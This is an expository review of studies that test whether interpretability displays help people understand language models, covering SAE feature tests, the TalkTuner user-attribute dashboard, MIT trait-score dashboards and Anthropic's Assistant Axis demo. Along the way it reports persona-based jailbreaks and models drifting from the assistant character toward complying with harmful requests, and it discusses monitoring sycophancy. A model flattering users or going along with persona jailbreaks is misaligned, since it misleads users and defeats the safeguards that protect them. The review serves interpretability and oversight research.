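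*Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) also tested people, but without giving them feature labels. Participants looked for the one text in a group that didn't activate the same feature as the others. Across 56 features, they found it 65% of the time on average, compared with 20% for guessing. They found it 78% of the time when the other texts were ones that activated the feature most strongly. They did worse with weaker activations but stayed well above chance.

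Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, count finding an intruder as a kind of prediction, because a person has to know what a model would produce to notice what it wouldn't. For a feature, the person works out what a few texts have in common and predicts which text lacks it. But someone who finds the intruder might be unable to say what the feature responds to, and the test doesn't show whether a label would have helped.

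In the intruder experiment, a language model's scores for the features closely followed people's, with a rank correlation of 0.85, which is one reason to have models take such tests instead of people. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), for example, two language models write descriptions of features and test each other's.

Cost is another reason. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated in 2023 that testing GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units on people would cost about $25,000. At the same price per unit, testing the roughly 12 million features active in Anthropic's sample from Claude 3 Sonnet would cost about $43 million. Researchers can test only a small share of features on people, but without such tests they can't know whether a label that helps a language model also helps a member of the public.

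### From one feature to the whole model

Someone who can predict when a feature activates may still be unable to predict what the model will output. In the Dallas example, a person could know exactly when the Texas feature is active and still not know whether the model will answer "Austin" or "Houston".

People may also predict correctly without learning anything from an attribution graph. Most people who know the capital of Texas, for example, can predict "Austin" without seeing any features. The occlusion study had the same problem on a smaller scale, because people scored 60% before they saw any reference images. A test of a whole language model therefore needs a group that sees only the prompt, and questions that people can't answer from the prompt alone.

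In an experiment in *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025), a judge receives a text, a model's continuation of it and, in some conditions, labels for the one to five most important features. The judge then decides whether training biased the model towards toxic text. Comparing decisions made with and without the labels shows whether the labels add anything to what the judge could infer from the text alone.

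The judge, however, was Qwen3-14B, a language model that the researchers used to simulate human decisions. The 0.85 correlation from the intruder test shows only that people and a language model find the same features easy or hard, so it offers little reassurance here. A language model might correctly use a label that a human auditor would misread, or the auditor might notice something in the text that the model missed. Repeating the experiment with human auditors, and including some models with no toxic bias, would show whether feature labels help auditors find real problems or just make them more suspicious.

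## Chat dashboards that show ordinary users the model's internal state

A chat dashboard shows readings from a model's activations next to an ordinary conversation. Its designers choose the readings in advance, so users don't have to search for a feature or work through an attribution graph. The format probably suits the general public better than the other displays. Researchers at the MIT Media Lab have run two experiments on whether such a dashboard helps people judge a chatbot, and the answer depends heavily on what counts as a correct judgment.

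### TalkTuner and the chatbot's picture of its user

In 2024, researchers at Harvard's Insight and Interaction Lab, led by Fernanda Viégas and Martin Wattenberg, built TalkTuner, a dashboard for a chatbot that runs on Meta's LLaMA. It estimates the chatbot's assumptions about the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. According to the Berkman Klein Center (2025), users see both the chatbot's guess and its level of confidence.

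TalkTuner gets its estimates from linear probes. A linear probe is a simple classifier that learns to sort activations into categories. For an attribute with two categories, it can take the form

probability = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·a + b))

Here, a is the activation, and training sets the numbers in w and b. If a = (2, 1), w = (1, −1) and b = 0, then w·a + b = 1 and the probability is about 73%. Training a probe requires many conversations in which the researchers already know the user's category, so the Harvard team used artificial ones.

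Users can also overrule a guess, and the system then steers the model to treat them differently. In a small user study, people liked seeing the chatbot's assumptions, felt more in control, and found that the dashboard helped them notice biased behaviour. The study looked at people's experience of the tool and didn't test whether they could predict what the chatbot would do.

TalkTuner is easier for its users to check than most displays of a model's internals, because they know their own age and education and can recognise a wrong guess. But a correct guess might only mean that the activations contain the information, not that the model uses it. To test whether it does, a user could switch the estimate of their income from low to high, ask the same question about holidays several times, and see whether the advice changes.

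The dashboard can only show categories that its designers chose. In *Demo of our TalkTuner system*, Chen explains that the team included non-binary as a gender, then removed it because the artificial conversations and the resulting classifiers confused it with sexual orientation. A non-binary user therefore sees only wrong guesses about their gender, and cannot learn how the chatbot would treat them if it guessed correctly.

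The Berkman Klein Center's *Inside the Black Box* (2026) presents the project as a reason to discuss whether AI developers should have to be more transparent. It quotes Wattenberg's argument that we don't expect another person to enter a conversation without assumptions, and should think of AI the same way. A rule requiring companies to disclose their models' assumptions about users would have to specify which ones, and how to check the probes. Even the centre's own summary wrongly lists race among the attributes TalkTuner estimates.

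### From a trait direction to a trait score

The MIT dashboards show a picture of the chatbot instead of the user, such as how empathetic or sycophantic it is. They start with a direction for each trait:

v = average activation with the trait − average activation with its opposite

In *Neural Transparency*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025) found the direction for empathy using pairs of opposite instructions written by Claude. One instruction told a model to respond with deep understanding and genuine care, and its opposite called for detachment, "focusing only on facts". They gave a small Llama model both kinds of instruction and asked it questions such as how to support a friend who has just lost a job. After another language model rejected the replies that didn't express the intended trait, they averaged the Llama model's activations for each side and subtracted one average from the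 other. Anthropic found its emotion vectors in much the same way.

A trait score measures how far a new activation points along such a direction. In a follow-up experiment, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration*, define it as

s = (a·v) / ‖v‖²

where a is the activation at the last token before the model replies.

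Suppose activations have two numbers, and the averages are (2, 0) for empathetic replies and (−1, −4) for cold ones. The direction is (3, 4), which has a length of 5. An activation of (2, 1) then gets a score of

(2·3 + 1·4) / 25 = 0.4

The researchers rescale the scores so that people can compare traits. If the highest empathy score they can produce is 0.8, the dashboard shows 0.4 as 50% "empathetic". It shows a negative score as a percentage "unempathetic", measured against the lowest score they can produce.

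Using zero as the cutoff can produce misleading labels. In this example, the empathetic average scores 0.24 and the cold average scores −0.76, so the halfway point is −0.26. An activation that scores −0.1 is closer to the empathetic average, but the dashboard would label it "unempathetic" because it is below zero. In a real model, zero may be a sensible cutoff, but the formula doesn't ensure this.

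### The Assistant Axis demo

The same kind of subtraction can produce a direction for a whole character. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) asked three open-weight models to play 275 roles, including an editor, a jester and a ghost. Each model answered the same 240 questions in every role and again as the ordinary assistant. The researchers then subtracted the average activation for the roles the model had fully adopted from the average for the ordinary assistant. Roles such as consultant and analyst are near the assistant end of the resulting axis, while ghost and hermit are near the other end.

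Anthropic reports that models stayed near the assistant end in simulated conversations about programming. They moved away when a simulated user was emotionally vulnerable or pressed them to reflect on their own nature. The further they moved, the more likely they were to comply with harmful requests, though some characters far from the assistant end still refused.

In January 2026, the researchers and Neuronpedia released *Assistant Axis* (2026), a public demo that shows two copies of Llama 3.3 70B side by side, with a scale from "Role-Play" to "Assistant". One copy is the ordinary model. The other uses activation capping, which moves an activation that falls outside the normal range for an assistant to the nearest edge of that range. If the normal range were 2 to 5, capping would leave a value of 3 unchanged and raise a value of −1 to 2.

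Anthropic found that when users tried to get around a model's safeguards by giving it another character, capping cut harmful replies by about half without lowering the model's scores on ability tests. Visitors to the demo can open prepared conversations about isolation, sycophancy and tax fraud, or start their own. Anthropic warns that some of the material refers to self-harm and may be distressing.

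Curious visitors can use the free chat to test their predictions. Before sending a message about a bad day, for example, they can guess which way the marker will move and whether the two replies will differ. The prepared conversations are less useful for this because they were chosen to show capping at its best.

The scale can also lead people to treat any movement as a fault. Neuronpedia advertised the demo with the question "Do you know if your model's drifting?", but a model asked to tell a pirate story should move towards "Role-Play". The scale leaves out a lot as well. Lu and colleagues found that all the main directions along which characters differ, taken together, account for only 19% to 34% of the variation in activations on ordinary chats. Neither Anthropic's article nor the demo page reports what visitors learned.

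### Designing a companion, with and without the display

The first MIT experiment, published in November 2025, tested a display on people. Karny and colleagues recruited 80 American adults through Prolific, a website for finding research participants, and asked each to design a chatbot for emotional support. Participants wrote a system prompt, predicted how strongly the chatbot would show various traits, then chatted with it for ten minutes. They could change the prompt at any time.

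About half of the participants also saw trait scores before they chatted. The scores appeared as a sunburst, a circular chart in which each trait has a wedge that extends further out as its score rises. It had a green sector for desirable traits, a red one for potentially harmful traits and a grey one for the rest. The other participants saw a list of the traits and their definitions.

The experiment compared participants' predictions with the trait scores, and the researchers report that participants misjudged 11 of 15 traits. The researchers excluded a sixteenth trait, toxicity, because its score never rose above zero. Participants expected more empathy, encouragement, honesty and humour than the scores indicated, and less sycophancy, formality and seriousness.

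Participants had a fairly good idea of which prompts would lead to higher scores, but they systematically misjudged the level of those scores. Their predictions were positively correlated with the scores on all 15 traits, with a correlation of 0.68 for empathy. Part of the mismatch may come from the rating scale. Participants rated each pair of opposite traits on a single scale from 0 to 10, and the researchers acknowledge that converting those ratings to match the scores may have made the predictions look too extreme.

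Some of the scores were also poor standards to judge people against. Karny and colleagues checked each one by having Claude write system prompts that expressed the trait at five levels, then measuring how well the scores followed those levels using R². R² is 1 if the scores lie exactly on a straight line and 0 if the levels explain none of the variation.

| Trait direction | R² |
|---|---|
| Empathy, sociality, formality, humour, toxicity | 0.73 to 0.90 |
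| Sycophancy, encouragement | 0.56 to 0.57 |
| Hallucination | 0.34 |

Four of the 11 "misjudged" traits (honest, sycophantic, encouraging and factual) depend on the three weakest directions. When a participant's prediction of how factual a chatbot would be differed from the hallucination score, the participant may well have been right.

The other kind of result compares people who saw the display with those who didn't, and here the display made little difference:

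| Measure | No display | Display |
|---|---|---|
| System prompts written | 1.58 | 1.64 |
| Messages sent to the chatbot | 9.13 | 8.19 |
| Got the character they wanted, out of 7 | 5.97 | 6.21 |
| Trust after the chat, out of 7 | 5.13 | 5.60 |
| Display was helpful, out of 7 | | 5.98 |
| Would want the display again, out of 7 | | 6.05 |

Only the difference in trust was statistically significant. People found the display helpful, but it had no measurable effect on what they did, and the two groups ended up with chatbots that had similar trait scores. The groups were also about equally confident that they could predict unintended behaviour.

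The researchers conclude that the display increased trust by 0.46 standard deviations, but their own figures give reasons to doubt this. The display group already reported slightly higher trust before seeing the display, though not significantly so, and the change from before to after didn't differ between the groups. Of the ten group comparisons the researchers list, only trust after the chat passed the usual threshold, with p = 0.042. If the display affected nothing and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one such result would be about 40%. They aren't independent, but a single result near the threshold is still weak evidence.

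If the effect on trust is real, it may not be good news. People trusted the chatbot more but were no more confident that they could predict its behaviour. They may simply have been reassured by a large green area on a chart. "Users trust chatbots more when they can see inside" would therefore be a poor summary for journalists to use.

A few comments suggest that some people learned something the measurements didn't capture. One participant had asked for honesty, saw on the display that the chatbot wasn't prioritising it, and then received false information. Another found that changing the prompt altered the chatbot's character far more than expected. The researchers suggest that the task may have been too easy, since most sensible prompts for an emotional-support chatbot produce acceptable results, and that ten minutes may have been too short.

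### A display that updates with every message

The second experiment, which first appeared in May 2026, was larger and harder. Karny and colleagues recruited 246 people and used a bigger model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They measured empathy, toxicity and sycophancy, as in the first experiment, and added romanticness, sophistication and roboticness. The chatbot's system prompt made it either a helpful assistant or a bold, independent AI willing to play any character.

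Everyone took part in two sessions:

1. They read the system prompt and rated how the chatbot would behave on each trait, from −10 to +10.
2. They chatted with it for ten minutes about whatever they liked.
3. They rated how it had behaved, on the same scales.

Nobody saw trait scores in the first session. In the second, the researchers assigned people at random to one of three conditions:

- **No display (81 people).** They saw a list of the traits with definitions.
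- **Static display (85 people).** They saw a sunburst calculated from the system prompt alone, which never changed.
- **Live display (80 people).** The sunburst updated after each message, and a second chart below it showed how a selected trait had changed over the conversation. A note such as "Behavioral Swing: Empathetic" announced the largest change.

To measure performance, the researchers converted each rating to a number between −1 and 1 and compared it with the trait score on the same scale. A participant's calibration error is

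error = √( (1/6) · Σ (rating − trait score)² )

with the sum running over the six traits. If someone is 0.6 too high on one trait and exactly right on the other five, the error is √(0.36/6), or about 0.24.

In the first session, the average error was about 0.6 to 0.7. In the second, people with either display did better than those with none. People with the live display also did better than those with the static one on the study's main measure, the average score over the whole conversation. The table gives the differences in standard deviations, and negative numbers mean lower error.

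| Rating | Compared with | Either display vs none | Live vs static |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the chat | Score from the system prompt | −0.49 | Same display at this point |
| After the chat | Score from the system prompt | −0.34 | No significant difference |
| After the chat | Score at the last message | −0.35 | No significant difference |
| After the chat | Average score over the chat | −0.36 | −0.32 |

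These effects are modest. If errors follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.36 means the average person with a display did better than about 64% of people without one. Most of the benefit came from the role-playing chatbot, whose scores were also harder for people to match in the first session.

Before and after the sessions, people also rated how well they could predict the chatbot. The ratings rose by 0.41 points out of 7 in the group with no display, but didn't rise in the groups that had one. Karny and colleagues think the displays tempered overconfidence, which would matter because people easily overestimate how well they understand mechanisms. But the rise was barely statistically significant (p = 0.046), and a significant change in one group but not in another doesn't show that the groups differ. A direct comparison of the groups on a similar question in the first experiment showed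 no difference.

### Better prediction, or agreement with the display?

A more basic problem with the calibration error is that the display showed the same trait scores that were used as the correct answers. A person can therefore reduce their error either by understanding the chatbot better or just by agreeing with the chart.

In the image-network experiments, people had to predict how strongly a unit would activate, so the activation was the right answer by definition. The MIT participants had to rate a chatbot's behaviour, so the researchers have to show that the activations measure that behaviour correctly.

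Before the chat, people in both display groups saw the sunburst beside the rating form, so they could copy their ratings from it. Karny and colleagues accept that comparing these ratings mainly checks whether people could read the chart, although this comparison produced the largest effect in the experiment.

The ratings after the chat are harder to dismiss. The researchers argue that people couldn't have read the answer off the display, because they had to judge the whole conversation and the display showed one moment at a time. One result supports this argument. If people in the live group had just copied the final chart, their advantage over the static group should have been largest when measured against the final score, but it was significant only when measured against the average.

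This rules out the simplest kind of copying. But someone who watches the empathy wedge for ten minutes can get a sense of its average size without learning anything about the chatbot's replies. People in the live group also reported consulting the display more when making their final ratings than people in the static group did.

A display can also teach people how to use the scale. Suppose a chatbot's honesty score stays at 0.4 throughout a conversation. Someone who considers the chatbot very honest might enter 0.9 and be wrong by 0.5, while someone who has seen 40% on the chart enters 0.4 and is exactly right. Yet both might expect the same replies to any question.

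One participant, P224, had the live display and asked the role-playing chatbot for advice on making friends and getting into audiobook narration. P224 gave the chatbot the highest possible rating for empathy because its replies seemed "very kind and empathetic". P224 had looked at the display but preferred to judge the text, explaining, "I can read how the AI responded".

The chatbot's empathy score was negative at every turn, averaging −0.38, so the researchers counted P224's rating as a large mistake. The gap of 1.38 on this trait would produce a calibration error of 0.56 even if the other five ratings were perfect. About 12% of participants did worse overall.

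Karny and colleagues acknowledge that the replies "read as supportive on the surface". They prefer the score because a model's text can hide what is going on inside it. For example, a model might flatter a user at the expense of accuracy with no sign of it in the reply. That is a good reason to use a score for sycophancy, since a user who doesn't know the facts can't tell that the model has distorted them. The argument is much weaker for empathy, because a chatbot that consistently writes kind and supportive replies is behaving empathetically in the only way a user can experience. The score would have been more useful than P224's judgement if it had predicted cold replies later, but the researchers don't show that it did.

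A more ordinary explanation is that the empathy direction partly measures something else. The researchers' example of an unempathetic instruction told the model to focus only on facts, so factual, practical prose may score low even when it is friendly. The other two published cases fit this explanation. One participant's chatbot became "unempathetic" when the conversation turned to retirement accounts, and another's averaged −0.46 for empathy over nine questions about politics and savings. Three conversations are too few to confirm this, and the score's zero point may also be in the wrong place, as in the earlier example with two numbers.

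The retirement case also provides some evidence that the scores are accurate. That participant, P146, had the static display, which showed a slightly positive empathy score, but found the chatbot "incredibly robotic and uncaring" and rated its empathy at −0.7. The live score was also negative, averaging −0.51 since the change of topic. P146 never saw the live score, so it couldn't have influenced the rating.

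### What the researchers validated

Karny and colleagues checked their scores before the second experiment. They had Claude write 100 system prompts for each of the six traits, ten at each level from 1 to 10. The scores followed the intended levels closely, with an R² of at least 0.90 for every trait, which is much better than in the first experiment. Three people then rated 60 of the prompts, and their ratings were on average about one point away from the intended level.

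These checks show that the scores respond to instructions in a system prompt, but not that they match the chatbot's behaviour several messages into a conversation, because the three people rated the prompts and not the replies. A misplaced zero also wouldn't affect R², which stays the same when every score shifts by the same amount.

In another check, the researchers sent the chatbot messages that Claude had written to bring out each trait. The scores moved in the intended directions, but by very different amounts. Messages meant to produce empathy raised the empathy score by 0.66 for the assistant and 0.69 for the role-player, while messages meant to produce sycophancy raised the sycophancy score by only 0.06 and 0.14. Either the messages didn't make the model very sycophantic, or the score isn't very sensitive to sycophancy, in which case the dashboard would be less reliable for catching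 flattery.

The first session also gives a reason to doubt the scores. People's average error for the assistant rose from 0.57, when they had seen only its system prompt, to 0.63 after they had read its replies for ten minutes. For the role-player, it rose from 0.63 to 0.71. The researchers conclude that a chatbot's output alone doesn't help people understand its underlying behaviour. But the scores may instead be measuring something other than the behaviour people see, since one would normally expect people to describe a chatbot's behaviour better after watching it.

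Another concern is that the live display's advantage over the static one was statistically significant only when measured against the average score (p = 0.037). The researchers argue, reasonably, that the average is the natural standard because participants had to judge the entire conversation. But they apparently didn't register their hypotheses in advance, since they recommend that future replications do so. Without registration, nobody outside the team can confirm that they chose this standard before seeing the results.

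The experiment therefore gives fairly good evidence that people, including those with no technical background, can read a display of trait scores and take it into account. It does not show whether they became better at predicting the chatbot. The team could test this by asking people to choose which of two replies the chatbot will give next, and scoring them against the real one. The display suits this test because it gets the trait scores from the model's activations before the model begins to write. It would be easier to have new people rate the existing conversations without seeing any scores, then check whether the participants with a display came closer to those ratings.

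Until someone has done this, the safest use of a trait score is as a reason to reread the conversation. The same applies to any scores in the Drift Calibrator, a public tool that appeared in October 2026. A mismatch between the score and the text is worth checking, but it doesn't show which is wrong.

The difference between prediction and agreement also matters to policymakers. In their first paper, Karny and colleagues proposed a standard disclosure of chatbot traits, similar to a nutrition label. In their second, they warn that a company could lower the sycophancy shown on its own dashboard to make its product look safer. If users have mainly learned to agree with their dashboard, they will agree with a false one too, though P224, who went back to the text after looking at the chart, would have been harder to fool.
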